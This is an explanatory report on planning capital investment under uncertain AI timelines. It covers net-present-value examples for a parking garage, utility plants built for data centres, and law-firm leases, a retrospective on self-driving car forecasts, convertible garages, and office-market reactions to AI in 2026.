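# How firms that depend on AI progress should plan capital investment when timelines are uncertain

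## What does a firm have to decide when it cannot know when AI will arrive?

Capital investment is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings, machinery, power stations and long leases. A firm spends the money at the start and earns it back slowly, so it has to guess what customers will want decades later. Artificial intelligence has made that guess harder for many *downstream firms*, which build no AI themselves but whose costs, demand or asset values depend on when AI becomes capable and widely used.

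A developer planning a multi-storey garage beside a shopping centre has to decide whether to build it without knowing when self-driving taxis will become common. Engineers intend parking structures to last 50 years, according to Parking Today's *Making Parking Decisions at 50*, but self-driving taxis need not park near their passengers and could empty this one long before then. A law firm signing a 15-year lease faces a similar risk, because if software takes over much of the work of junior lawyers, the firm will still have to pay rent on empty offices. Fifteen years is long but not unusual, since the hundred highest-grossing American law firms now sign for more than 11 years on average, according to Avison Young's *Competition for top U.S. office space pushes law firms into longer commitments* (2026).

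The garage and the lease lose money if AI comes early, but an electric utility's new power plants lose money if AI's demand for electricity falls short or moves elsewhere. In August 2025 Louisiana regulators let the utility Entergy build three gas-fired plants, at a cost of $3.2 billion, to serve a data centre that Meta is building in the north of the state (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). Meta's contract for the power lasts 15 years, but Entergy spreads the plants' cost over 30. In testimony for consumer and environmental groups that opposed the plan, Kunkel (*Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel*, 2025) cites Entergy's own estimate that customers would still owe about 48% of the plants' total cost when the first contract ends.

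### Sunk cost and net present value

A *sunk cost* is money that a firm cannot recover if the plan changes, such as the cost of building a garage. Rent under a lease is nearly a sunk cost, because the firm owes it whether or not it needs the space, though subletting may recover some of it.

To judge an investment before sinking the money, firms usually work out its *net present value* (NPV): future receipts minus costs, each discounted to today's money. Suppose the garage costs $20 million, all of it sunk, and earns $2 million a year after running costs. The developer discounts at 8% a year, so a dollar due next year counts as 93 cents and a dollar due in year 15 as about 32 cents. If drivers keep coming for T years, then in millions of dollars

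NPV = −20 + 2/1.08 + 2/1.08² + … + 2/1.08^T = −20 + 25 × (1 − 1.08^−T).

Over the full 50 years the receipts are worth $24.5 million today and the NPV is +$4.5 million. If drivers stop coming after 15 years, the receipts are worth $17.1 million and the NPV is −$2.9 million. The garage breaks even at 21 years, so before building it the developer has to decide how likely it is to have customers for that long. Once it is built, the $20 million construction cost has already been spent, so the garage is worth keeping open as long as it takes in more than it costs to run, even if building it was a mistake.

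### Why a single date misleads

A *timeline* is a forecast of when an AI capability will arrive. A firm needs it as a probability for each period, rather than the single year people often quote. For example, suppose the garage developer thinks self-driving taxis will end the demand for parking in year 10, year 25 or year 40, each equally likely. The average date is year 25.

| Demand ends in | Receipts in today's money | NPV |
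|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | $13.4 million | −$6.6 million |
| Year 25 | $21.3 million | +$1.3 million |
| Year 40 | $23.8 million | +$3.8 million |
| Average of the three | $19.5 million | −$0.5 million |

A developer who plans on the average arrival date expects a profit of $1.3 million and builds, but the average outcome across the possible dates is a loss. This is because discounting makes late years nearly worthless. If taxis come 15 years earlier than average, they cost the developer $7.9 million, while a 15-year delay adds only $2.5 million. Planning on the most likely date is no safer, and that date may be far from the average when the spread is lopsided.

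Savage (2002) gave the name "the flaw of averages" to the problem that "plans based on assumptions about average conditions usually go wrong." De Neufville, Scholtes and Wang (2006), in *Real Options by Spreadsheet*, measured its effect in a model of a parking garage based on a real English development. With a single forecast of demand, the best design had six levels and an NPV of $6.24 million. When they ran 2,000 scenarios with demand up to 50% above or below the forecast, the same design was worth $2.87 million on average, because a full garage turns extra drivers away while an empty one still costs money. A five-level garage did slightly better.

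The usual remedy is to vary the forecast by about 10% in each direction and check whether the project still makes money. Lecturers in a course on MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as a milder form of the same error, and the first garage is an example. Varying year 25 by 10% gives a range from about year 22 to year 28. The garage makes money throughout that range, so it would pass the test even though it loses money on average.

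The range of plausible arrival dates for AI is very wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert thought arrival before 2100 was 80% likely, so the overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date with even odds therefore falls somewhat after 2050.

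Forecasts on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, have an earlier median date. In February 2026, they averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus defines AGI differently, so the two sets of forecasts are not about quite the same event. Still, if a law firm signs a 15-year lease at the end of 2026, one median date falls well within the lease and the other falls nine years after it ends in 2041.

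Forecasts of when AI will arrive also change. The Metaculus median was still 50 years away in 2020, then fell steeply, and rose by two years in the year to February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters brought his median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, which is less time than it takes to design a garage.

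### Capability, deployment and demand

Most published timelines also forecast a different date from the one a downstream firm needs. The *capability date* is when a system can do a task, the *deployment date* is when the system is in wide use, and the *demand date* is when that use changes demand for the firm's own asset. For the garage, these are the year a car can drive itself through the city, the year such cars are common there, and the year the parking bays stand empty.

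In the garage calculation, T is the year parking demand ends. If engineers solve self-driving in year 10 but drivers keep parking until year 25, a developer who sets T to 10 will calculate a loss of $6.6 million and reject a project that would have made $1.3 million.

A large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked when full automation would be feasible, not when firms would adopt it. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and urges readers not to reduce them to one median year. He offers a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 as a fairer summary. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. An earlier analysis of the same survey found a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about automating every task, but by 2110 when it was about automating every occupation.

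AI use can spread quickly without reducing demand for office space, as it has in American law firms. Cushman & Wakefield's *Law Firms Drive Office Growth for Premium Space* (2026) reports that the share of firms actively using AI rose from 17% in 2023 to 62%, yet law firms leased 31% more space over the past four quarters than in 2019. Cushman & Wakefield is a property broker and benefits when firms lease offices, "using AI" can mean very little, and new leases don't measure how many desks are occupied. Results were more evenly split in a survey by CBRE, another broker, in which 28% of firms expected to expand and 26% to shrink, according to ABA Journal's *Legal industry is expanding its office footprint, new report finds* (2026). Neither source shows AI emptying law offices so far, but it could still do so before leases signed this year run out.

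The three dates may also come out of order. Data centres draw power to train models before anyone uses those models, so demand for a utility's power can come first.

### Two opposite errors

A firm can expect demand to arrive earlier or later than it does. An *early-built asset* serves a technology that arrives later than the firm expected. An *overtaken asset* serves the old way of working and loses its use when the technology arrives. Either can become a *stranded asset*, which loses much of its value before the firm has recovered its cost.

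A developer who builds for the taxis instead of building the garage can also lose money. Suppose the developer uses the site for a taxi charging depot on the same terms as the garage, with $20 million sunk, $2 million a year and a 50-year life, but no income until the taxis come. If they come in year 10, the depot misses its ten most valuable years of income and has an NPV of −$9.0 million, while the garage has an NPV of −$6.6 million. With these numbers, the depot is profitable only if the taxis come within two years, and the garage only if they take at least 21. If they come between those dates, the developer loses money by committing the whole site to either building.

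The negotiation over the Louisiana plants raises the same problem. Entergy argues that if Meta leaves in 2041, the three plants will save Entergy from building four others that it expects to need between 2041 and 2044. Its regulatory affairs manager told the commission that Meta would in effect have given the utility replacements for an ageing fleet, The Center Square reported in August 2025. Kunkel objects to the timing. The first of those four plants would have to open in August 2041 and would take about 40 months to build, but Meta need only give 12 months' notice, by November 2040. Entergy would be well into construction before it knew Meta's decision, so it risks having too many plants if it builds and Meta leaves, or too few if it waits and Meta stays. Kunkel also doubts that all the later plants would be necessary, since an independent forecast for the regional grid operator puts demand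 growth in the area at only 0.94% a year. Entergy's defence is reasonable if its other customers' demand grows as it expects, but nobody can check that until the 2040s.

A contract can decide who bears such a loss, but it cannot remove it. The Louisiana contract includes a termination fee that does not cover the full cost of the project, so other customers carry part of the risk. In June 2026 Indiana regulators approved a different arrangement for some $7 billion of investment to supply Amazon's data centres, in which a separate company owns the generating plants and its investors, not other customers, would bear the loss. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) summarises testimony on what the owner could do with stranded plants, such as supplying another data centre or selling power on the open market. These options would be weakest if demand from data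 centres fell short everywhere at once.

### Four moves

Faced with a wide timeline, a firm can commit, wait, stage the investment or pay for flexibility.

Committing means building or signing for the whole investment now. This is the right choice when the asset will earn back its cost well before any plausible demand date, or when a customer will guarantee the payments for long enough. Otherwise the firm is relying on demand arriving within only part of the range of dates it considers plausible.

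A firm that waits spends nothing up front and can learn more, but it gives up the early receipts, which count for most. It may also lose the opportunity. By Avison Young's count, only 12.3% of space in the best American office buildings is available, and almost nobody is building more. A law firm that waits three years to see what AI does to its staffing may find that the space it wanted has been taken.

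Staging means building a first part and adding the rest as demand appears. IEEFA (2026), a research institute that employs Kunkel and is critical of new gas plants, faults Entergy for slowing its renewable projects, which a utility can add in steps as demand grows. Meta is paying for something similar in Texas, where 813 small modular gas generators will power its El Paso data centre for a five-year "bridge period", according to Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026). Small steps can cost more per unit than one large plant, and a firm that stages must be able to build the next part quickly.

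Paying for flexibility means buying a *real option*: the right, without the obligation, to delay, expand, convert or abandon a physical investment later. The extra cost is the *flexibility premium*. Amazon has such an option in Indiana, which lets it make one cut of 1,200 megawatts, half the capacity it has ordered, by March 2029 (Yussman 2026). In the garage that de Neufville and colleagues studied, the option was footings and columns strong enough to carry extra levels, which added about 5% to the construction bill. An option's value depends on how wide the range of possible timelines is and how soon the firm would use it. When the Portuguese government first bridged the mouth of the Tagus, it paid considerably more than a bridge for cars alone required so that it could add a second deck for trains one day. Trains began using the bridge many years later.

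## What did forecasters say about self-driving cars, and what happened?

Between 2015 and 2019, carmakers, consultants and government agencies published many forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive. The earliest of those dates have passed, so we can check those forecasts against what happened.

Many of the forecasts use a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers that runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car drives itself wherever and whenever a human could. A Level 4 car drives itself only in certain areas or conditions. For a garage owner, this means Level 4 taxis can replace some trips in one city, but the forecasts of empty garages mostly assume something close to Level 5 almost everywhere.

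### Dates from the companies building the cars

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021, "available in high volumes". It planned to triple its test fleet that year, to about 30 cars. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprints the press release, in which Ford also said it would invest $75 million in Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors, and double its Silicon Valley staff. On its website Ford limited the promise to "geo-fenced" areas, which have fixed boundaries. Ford had reasons to name an early date, since it was recruiting engineers and wanted to look like a leader. Still, 2021 was in line with most of the car industry, and Electrek thought Google and Tesla were aiming for earlier.

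Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went much further at an investor event on 22 April 2019. "Next year for sure," he said, Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road. According to Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, Musk said the software would be complete by the end of 2019, good enough by mid-2020 that nobody in the car need pay attention, and approved by regulators in at least some places by the end of 2020. Owners would hire out their own Teslas through an app, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30% of the fares, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. The forecast was therefore a pitch to car buyers as well as investors, though Fortune (2019) reported that the shares fell 3.9%.

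Musk had missed such dates before. According to Dennin's list, he said in 2013 that cars could do 90% of their own driving within three years. In June 2015 he expected full self-driving within three years, in December 2015 within about two, and in November 2018 within one. Anyone deciding on a garage in 2019 could have looked up this record and seen that the predicted dates had generally moved later as time passed.

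### Forecasts of empty garages

*Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017), a report from the think tank RethinkX, forecast that shared electric robotaxis would carry 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which its model put in 2021. It expected the number of passenger vehicles to fall from 247 million to 44 million.

Arbib and Seba based their argument on cost per mile. A robotaxi would cover at least ten times as many miles a year as a private car and last for 500,000 miles, so its purchase price would be spread over many more miles. Competition would push fares down towards cost, until a ride cost between a tenth and a quarter as much per mile as buying a new car. As people gave up their cars, dealers and repair shops would close, making car ownership more expensive and less convenient, and even more people would give up their cars. They called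 this outcome inevitable.

Bertoncello and Wee (2015), in *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world*, estimated for McKinsey that the United States could need 5.7 billion fewer square metres of parking because of self-driving cars, partly because cars that drop off their passengers first can park closer together. The Detroit Free Press, in *Autonomous Vehicles Will Alter Cityscapes* (2015), said this would happen by 2050. Bertoncello and Wee thought fully autonomous cars were unlikely to be on the roads by 2020–22. Deloitte forecast that shared autonomous vehicles, which would rarely park, could cover more than half of US miles by 2040. McKinsey and Deloitte both sell advice to companies that have to respond to such changes, so they may benefit from dramatic forecasts.

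The most widely repeated forecast was a 90% cut in parking. *Autonomous Communities* (Smith 2018), a talk by a parking consultant at Walker Consultants, listed about a dozen outlets that had repeated it and traced it to studies that measured something else. PricewaterhouseCoopers had written in 2013 about car ownership, reportedly to get manufacturers' attention. A Georgia Tech study did find a 90% fall in parking demand, but only among people who used shared cars for every trip. Smith's own estimate was a fall of 10 to 40%. Her firm designs garages and so has an interest in a lower number, but that doesn't affect her point about what the studies measured.

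Self-driving cars could empty downtown garages even if they are privately owned. In *Bargain-Hunting Robocars Could Spell the End for Downtown Parking*, Harper and Samaras (2019) simulated such cars in Seattle, with each one dropping off its owner and then parking wherever was cheapest. The cars stopped using paid downtown lots because there was enough free parking just outside downtown. Even if every car that parks downtown were autonomous, the extra trips would add only about 2.5% to the region's daily mileage. The two engineers, who were not selling self-driving cars, thought the cars might be on the roads "within the next decade or two".

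### Slower forecasts

US government agencies mostly avoided giving a single date. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017) recorded that some forecasters expected market-ready Level 3 to 5 cars within five years, while others expected a much longer wait. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that many of the people it consulted expected conventional vehicles to stay on the roads for decades. Smith showed her audience a federal forecast that driverless ride-hailing would arrive in 2027, at a time when many others were predicting 2021.

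Todd Litman, of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, has been updating a sceptical forecast for transport planners since 2013. He reasons from earlier car technologies, which spread slowly because cars are expensive, last a long time and face heavy regulation. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years and airbags took 25. In an earlier edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, he expected the first benefits in the 2020s or 2030s and most of the effects, including less need for parking, in the 2040s to 2050s. Litman (2026) now expects the first benefits in the 2030s and most effects in the 2040s to 2060s. He thinks half of new vehicles will be autonomous in 2045 at the earliest, and half of all vehicles on the road in 2060.

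Litman blames the early forecasts on the financial interests that most of the optimists had in the industry. That fits Ford and Tesla well. He also gives the RethinkX report as an example but doesn't say what RethinkX stood to gain. Financial interest cannot be the whole explanation, since Smith, who doubted the 90% figure, still told her audience to expect Level 5 cars by 2025 to 2027.

### What had happened by late 2026

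Ford had no such taxi in service in 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, carried paying passengers in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

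Tesla's predicted million robotaxis did not appear in 2020 either. In June 2025 the company was preparing a test with 10 or 12 cars, according to AP's *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025). Musk then predicted that half of all Americans would soon live in a Tesla robotaxi service area, but that prediction also failed, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026).

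Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, did better. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, so forecasts that claimed only that a driverless taxi service would exist by 2021 were right. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, which was 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). However, the third quarter as a whole had 3% fewer rides than the second.

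These numbers are tiny beside total US travel. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, or about 133 million a year at that rate. A government projection in Thomasnet's *Driverless vehicles could increase energy needs* implies that Americans drove about 2.8 trillion miles in cars and light trucks in 2017. Waymo's California driving is therefore about one mile in every 21,000. If all US robotaxis together drove three times as far as Waymo does in California, which is only a guess, they would account for about one mile in 7,000.

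| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: Level 4 taxis in high volume | 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| US government, as shown by Smith in 2018: driverless ride-hailing | 2027 | Running in 14 cities |
| Arbib and Seba, 2017: robotaxis carry 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | Far below 1% |
| Deloitte: shared autonomous cars cover over half of US miles | 2040 | Far below 1% |
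| Bertoncello and Wee, 2015: 5.7 billion square metres less parking | 2050 | Too early to judge |

### Why the cars came late

The main technical reason is that unusual situations are much harder to automate than ordinary driving, and no complete list of them exists. Litman writes that test vehicles may be able to reach 80 to 90% of the places people want to go, and that each further gain is harder. He points out that most drivers warned about teenagers in zombie kangaroo costumes could roughly predict what they would encounter, but a computer with no such category could not.

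Developers often measure progress in miles driven, which is a poor way to predict dates. In July 2016 Tesla estimated that worldwide approval would take about 6 billion miles of driving, and its cars were then covering about 3 million miles a day. At that rate it would have reached the total in early 2022, or sooner as its fleet grew. According to CleanTechnica, Musk seemed to be saying in January 2026 that Tesla needed another 3 billion miles. Waymo relies partly on remote staff, who helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times for every hundred rides.

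Safety approval was also slower than forecast. The RethinkX model assumed that regulators would approve the cars in 2021 and that consumer demand would then drive adoption, but each state sets its own rules and can withdraw permission, as California did with Cruise. Waymo did not receive approval to expand across 18 Californian counties until August 2026, and earlier that year it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

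Cost held back private self-driving cars as well as taxis. In 2021, Mercedes-Benz introduced a Level 3 system that let drivers look away from the road in slow, dense traffic. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* explains that such systems are expensive because they need backup equipment, and that rules differ between countries. Mercedes dropped the system from its latest model update in early 2026.

Forecasters disagree about the cost per mile of robotaxis. RethinkX expected 16 cents, and Smith said nearly all other consultants expected at least double that. RethinkX's estimate was lower partly because it assumed each taxi would drive 110,000 miles a year, while a New York taxi drives about 70,000. Driving without passengers also makes such a low cost harder to reach. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's Californian miles had no passenger aboard, so fares from about half the miles had to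 cover the cost of all of them. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers. If so, the empty share could fall again.

Finally, robotaxi companies have to open one city at a time. At the 2019 event, Musk said that Teslas already had the hardware to drive themselves and needed only a software update. Waymo has to put its own cars in each city and admit riders gradually. In early September 2026, it began admitting people in San Diego and Tampa who had signed up, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone could ride.

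### Wrong about the date, right about the direction?

RethinkX says its forecast is coming true. Looking back after eight years, Libby notes in *From Prediction to Reality* that no robotaxi service existed in 2017, whereas Waymo and Tesla now run them in the United States and Baidu and Pony.ai run them in China. The services started in large cities, as Arbib and Seba predicted. However, Libby's summary leaves out the forecast's 2021 approval date and 95% figure.

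There is little evidence yet that people will give up their own cars, which is the claim that matters most to garages. Libby notes that annual US car sales have fallen from about 18 million to 16 million, but robotaxis drive far too few miles to have caused that. Whether people give up their cars depends largely on cost. Litman expects a robotaxi to cost less than a taxi with a driver but more than driving one's own car. Robotaxis would then mostly replace taxis, which hardly use garages anyway. If RethinkX is right about cost instead, most garages will eventually lose their customers.

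Litman's forecasts could also be too slow. His comparison with airbags and automatic transmissions assumes that a new technology spreads only as households replace their cars, but people can ride in a robotaxi without buying a car. His April 2026 edition still describes autonomous vehicles as in "development and testing stages", although Waymo's rides in California peaked at 330,000 a week that month.

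A developer needs to know when self-driving cars will reduce parking demand, as well as whether they will. Suppose the $20 million garage from the earlier example had opened in 2017. Its NPV would be −$4.2 million if parking demand ended in 2030, when RethinkX expected robotaxis to take over, and +$4.1 million if demand lasted until 2060, when Litman expects half of all vehicles to be autonomous.

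That garage needs customers until 2038 to break even. Robotaxis now drive perhaps one US mile in 7,000, by the guess above. If their mileage grew by 50% a year, as Waymo's Californian rides did in the year to September, they would reach a tenth of US driving in about 2043. If it doubled every year, as Waymo's Californian mileage nearly did, they would get there in about 2036. Neither rate is likely to hold for that long, and a garage in central San Francisco would lose customers well before the average American garage did.

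## How did property developers and landlords respond?

Developers who read the forecasts of empty garages still had to provide parking, because tenants wanted it and most cities required it. From about 2015, a few built garages that owners could later convert into flats, offices or shops. The owner pays for this real option during construction and uses it only if drivers stop coming.

The idea was a century old. When cars were new and nobody knew how common they would become, some builders put up garages with flat floors and a lift to move the cars. One in Saint Paul, Minnesota, has since served as a warehouse, offices and flats (Blumgart 2018, *Future-Proofing Parking*).

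### What makes a garage convertible

Modern garages are much harder to reuse. Their floors slope so that rain and melting snow run to the drains, their ceilings are low, and ramps take up much of the interior. Blumgart writes that a convertible garage needs flat floors, removable ramps, ceilings of 10 to 15 feet rather than the usual 10 or less, and stronger floors, since the contents of a home or office can weigh more than parked cars. Garages can also be too wide. An architect told the National Association of Realtors that a garage can be 200 feet across, while an office building is often only 120, so daylight would not reach the middle of a converted garage. Some designs put the ramps in the centre, so that removing them would leave an open courtyard.

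The usual estimate is that convertible parking garages cost 17% more than conventional ones. That figure comes from the property broker CBRE, which surveyed real estate professionals in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars are coming, but developers aren't reducing parking yet, survey finds*. Andy Cohen, who then jointly ran the architecture firm Gensler, estimated 10 to 15%, but Gensler designs such garages and has a reason to prefer a low number. The extra cost per parking space may be higher than 17%, because convertible garages hold fewer cars per square foot, according to Gindrat's *AVs could change the economics of parking garages*, which also repeats CBRE's figure.

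On the $20 million garage from the earlier example, a 17% premium is $3.4 million, about three-quarters of the $4.5 million the garage would earn if drivers kept coming for all 50 years.

Most office developers in the 2018 survey were unwilling to pay the premium for a convertible garage, and most were also reluctant to build smaller garages. Andrea Cross, who led CBRE's office research in the Americas, expected tenants' demand for parking to stay strong for another five years. The developers also expected to sell their buildings before parking demand fell. They would then recover the premium only if buyers paid extra for convertible garages, and buyers were not asking for them. Even a developer who believed the forecasts about self-driving cars therefore had a reason to build an ordinary garage.

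### Four garages designed for a second use

Some developers designed convertible garages. The first well-known one is in the 84.51° Centre in Cincinnati, which opened in 2015. The building's three above-ground parking levels have the same high ceilings and concrete columns as its offices. One of its architects said in Interior Design's *Gensler Turns Old Parking Lot Into a Mixed-Use Development in Cincinnati* (2016) that the garage could become offices if the main tenant, a data-analysis subsidiary of the supermarket company Kroger, needed more space on the cramped downtown site.

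In *The Game-Changer for Future Cities*, Cohen presented the same floors as preparation for driverless cars and wrote that most experts agreed the car as we know it would be "largely obsolete by 2030". The floors suit either purpose, but nobody seems to have needed them for either. CommercialCafe's listing *84.51° Centre*, updated in July 2025, still shows 1,202 parking spaces. It also marks the building as for lease, so the owner may have offices to fill before it needs more.

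The apartment landlord AvalonBay planned an 842-car garage beneath 475 flats in the Arts District of Los Angeles. Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2017 that the garage's level floors would allow AvalonBay to turn it into shops, a gym and a theatre. Builders finished the complex by May 2024, according to Griffin Capital (2024), an investor in the project, and Urbanize LA found that it had all 842 parking spaces.

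AvalonBay has little reason to convert the garage floors to shops, because in March 2025 its brochure *AVA Arts District* (2025) was still advertising empty units on the ground floor, the largest 14,801 square feet. It would also need the city's permission. Mark Janda, the AvalonBay executive in charge, said only that the design gave the company the flexibility to go back to the city and ask for a change of use. A city can therefore refuse a conversion even after a garage owner has paid for flat floors.

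The Denver garage may never have been built as planned. In October 2016 a developer said that more than 700 above-ground parking spaces in the first phase of its project would be convertible to homes, offices or shops (Brazeal 2016, *Planned Obsolescence for Denver Parking*). The project was probably the World Trade Center Denver, which Blumgart listed in March 2018 among convertible garages under construction. Two years later the builders had only cleared the site and begun preparing it (Stern 2020, *Swinerton Builders break ground on WTC Denver campus*). The developers now plan to build the World Trade Center in a different part of the city, where a two-storey garage with 480 spaces has reached its full height (Naked Denver, *Fox Park's World Trade Center Parking Garage Tops Out*).

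The most ambitious plan was for Mission Rock, a district that the San Francisco Giants baseball team is building with the developer Tishman Speyer on its stadium's car park. It included a ten-storey garage with 2,100 spaces and removable ramps. Kristen Hall, an urban designer on the project, said an above-ground space in the Bay Area could cost up to $60,000. At that price, the garage would cost $126 million.

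The Giants have not built the garage. SocketSite (2017) reported that the last of four phases might begin as early as 2025 or as late as 2047. The first phase consisted of four buildings, none of them a garage (The Architect's Newspaper, 2022), and replaced about half of the car park (SFYIMBY, *YIMBY Visits Mission Rock, San Francisco*). The Giants' own web page, *Mission Rock*, still describes the garage as something to come. Self-driving cars may have had nothing to do with the delay, but it has worked out well for the Giants, who have not yet spent $126 million on a garage and can easily build on the remaining surface lot later.

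Owners have converted other garages, including some not designed for it. *Work, park, live* (Caulfield, 2018) describes a Cincinnati garage, once a factory, that a hotel company turned into a hotel. In Pittsburgh, a developer spent $17 million turning three floors of a garage into 62 flats, or about $274,000 a flat. Northwestern University fitted an 11,000-square-foot innovation centre into one floor of a garage near Chicago that happened to have flat floors. In these cases the owner had a better use for the space at the time. Gensler's Joseph Brancato told the Wall Street Journal that converting one Denver garage into offices could return more than 40% (Putzier, *Self-driving cars could kill parking garages. Here's how developers are responding*). Gensler sells such designs, and its prediction depended on demand for the offices.

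### What changed parking demand

Self-driving cars were one of several reasons to expect less parking, and articles from 2017 and 2018 tend not to distinguish between them. Another was ride-hailing, which was already in use. A transport consultant who advised Oakland told Pew Charitable Trusts that drivers were finding it cheaper to take an Uber than to drive, and that developers were questioning whether to build garages at $70,000 a space.

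Zoning changed too, mostly for reasons unrelated to automation. Buffalo, Miami and Seattle were reducing or dropping their minimum parking requirements for new buildings. Arlington, Virginia, cut its requirement from 0.8 spaces per home to 0.2 near its subway stations, partly in the hope of cheaper housing. These rules affect how much parking developers build, so a smaller garage in one of those cities is weak evidence that anyone there believed the forecasts. Denver, by contrast, required the ground floor of any stand-alone downtown garage to be suitable for another use.

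Remote work was probably the biggest change for office garages, and hardly anyone planning them in 2017 was preparing for it. Office attendance has settled at about three days a week, according to *AI and the Future of Office* (2026) by Newmark, another property broker. A commuter who drives in three days a week instead of five uses the garage 40% less. Robotaxis, by contrast, still account for a tiny fraction of US driving.

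Some garages have stayed full anyway. The owner of an office building in Denver's River North district raised its parking capacity by about 15% after the city allowed it to stack cars, according to Beacon Capital's *A creative trophy to transform River North*. The owner would be unlikely to do this if its tenants had stopped driving. But this is one popular building, and the owner was describing its own success.

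A convertible garage protects its owner whichever of these causes reduces demand for parking. But remote work reduced demand for both offices and office parking, so an owner who paid for a garage that could become offices now has the option to create a kind of space that is already in surplus. About 18% of American office space was vacant in mid-2026, according to the data firm CoStar.

### Two days in February 2026

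In 2026, office landlords faced a forecast that AI would reduce the number of office workers. Investors reacted much faster than garage developers had. Among property brokers, CBRE's shares fell 20% over two days in mid-February, Cushman & Wakefield's 12%, JLL's 7.6% and Newmark's 4.2%, according to Walter-Warner's *AI jitters hammer office REITs, brokerages in two-day rout*. An index of office REITs, which are companies that own buildings and pay most of their income to shareholders, fell 4.2%. New products from the AI company Anthropic had set off the selling, which had already hit software makers, insurers and wealth managers. By midday on Friday, the REIT index had risen nearly 4% and CBRE more than 5%.

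It is unclear whether investors were mainly worried about office space. Joe Dickstein, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Bloomberg that week that the market was pricing in mass losses of office jobs. By April he told the German broadcaster DW that the main fear was that AI would replace the brokers themselves, and that the risk to office workers was secondary (DW's *Will AI doom office space to history?* (2026)). His second explanation fits the size of the falls better, since three of the four brokers fell much further than the landlords.

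Landlords' shares had been falling for longer than that. In the 12 months to 17 February, the 15 office REITs tracked by the industry body Nareit lost 16.4% of their value on average, while the price of office buildings rose 2% in the year to January, according to Bisnow's *AI Is Undermining Wall Street's Faith In Office's Comeback* (2026). AI was one cause, and the cost of attracting tenants was another. SL Green, Manhattan's largest office landlord, had leased 93% of its space there at the end of 2025, but tenants were paying rent on only 86.7%, because new leases often begin with free rent. Landlords also give tenants money to fit out their offices, and these allowances were 69% higher than in 2015–2019.

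Paying for a tenant's fit-out and waiving the first months' rent makes landlords more sensitive to AI timelines, because they give up money early and earn it back later. Vikram Malhotra, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, worried that if jobs disappeared just as the free rent ended, the extra income would never arrive. He also expected landlords to suffer if AI disappointed, because a recession might follow.

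### Leases since the sell-off

Tenants kept signing leases even as technology companies announced 81,747 layoffs, and JLL's leasing business grew 16% in the first quarter of 2026, according to GlobeSt's *AI Boom Lifts Office Leasing Even as Tech Layoffs Remain Elevated* (2026). In the second quarter, tenants signed new leases on 115 million square feet, about 9% below the quarterly average for 2015 to 2019, according to CoStar figures in Auchincloss (2026), *What's Next for the U.S. Office Market?* The vacancy rate had fallen by half a percentage point in a year. Newmark counted 62 million square feet of leasing in the third quarter, according to Davis (2026), *Stabilizing Footprints, Demand Shifts Drive U.S. Office Leasing in Q3*. The difference between the two totals is too large to be a real fall in three months and probably comes from how the two companies count.

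Much of this demand came from AI. Technology companies took 16.8% of the office space leased in 2025 and 22.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CBRE's *AI Investment Fuels Office Leasing Recovery Across Major Markets* (2026). The hundred largest technology leases in the year to March 2026 were in 14 markets, down from 21 a year earlier, according to GlobeSt's *Tech Tenants Are Leasing Bigger Offices in Fewer Markets* (2026). A landlord in San Francisco can therefore profit from AI while one in Memphis gets nothing from it, but the San Francisco landlord is also exposed if AI companies stop growing.

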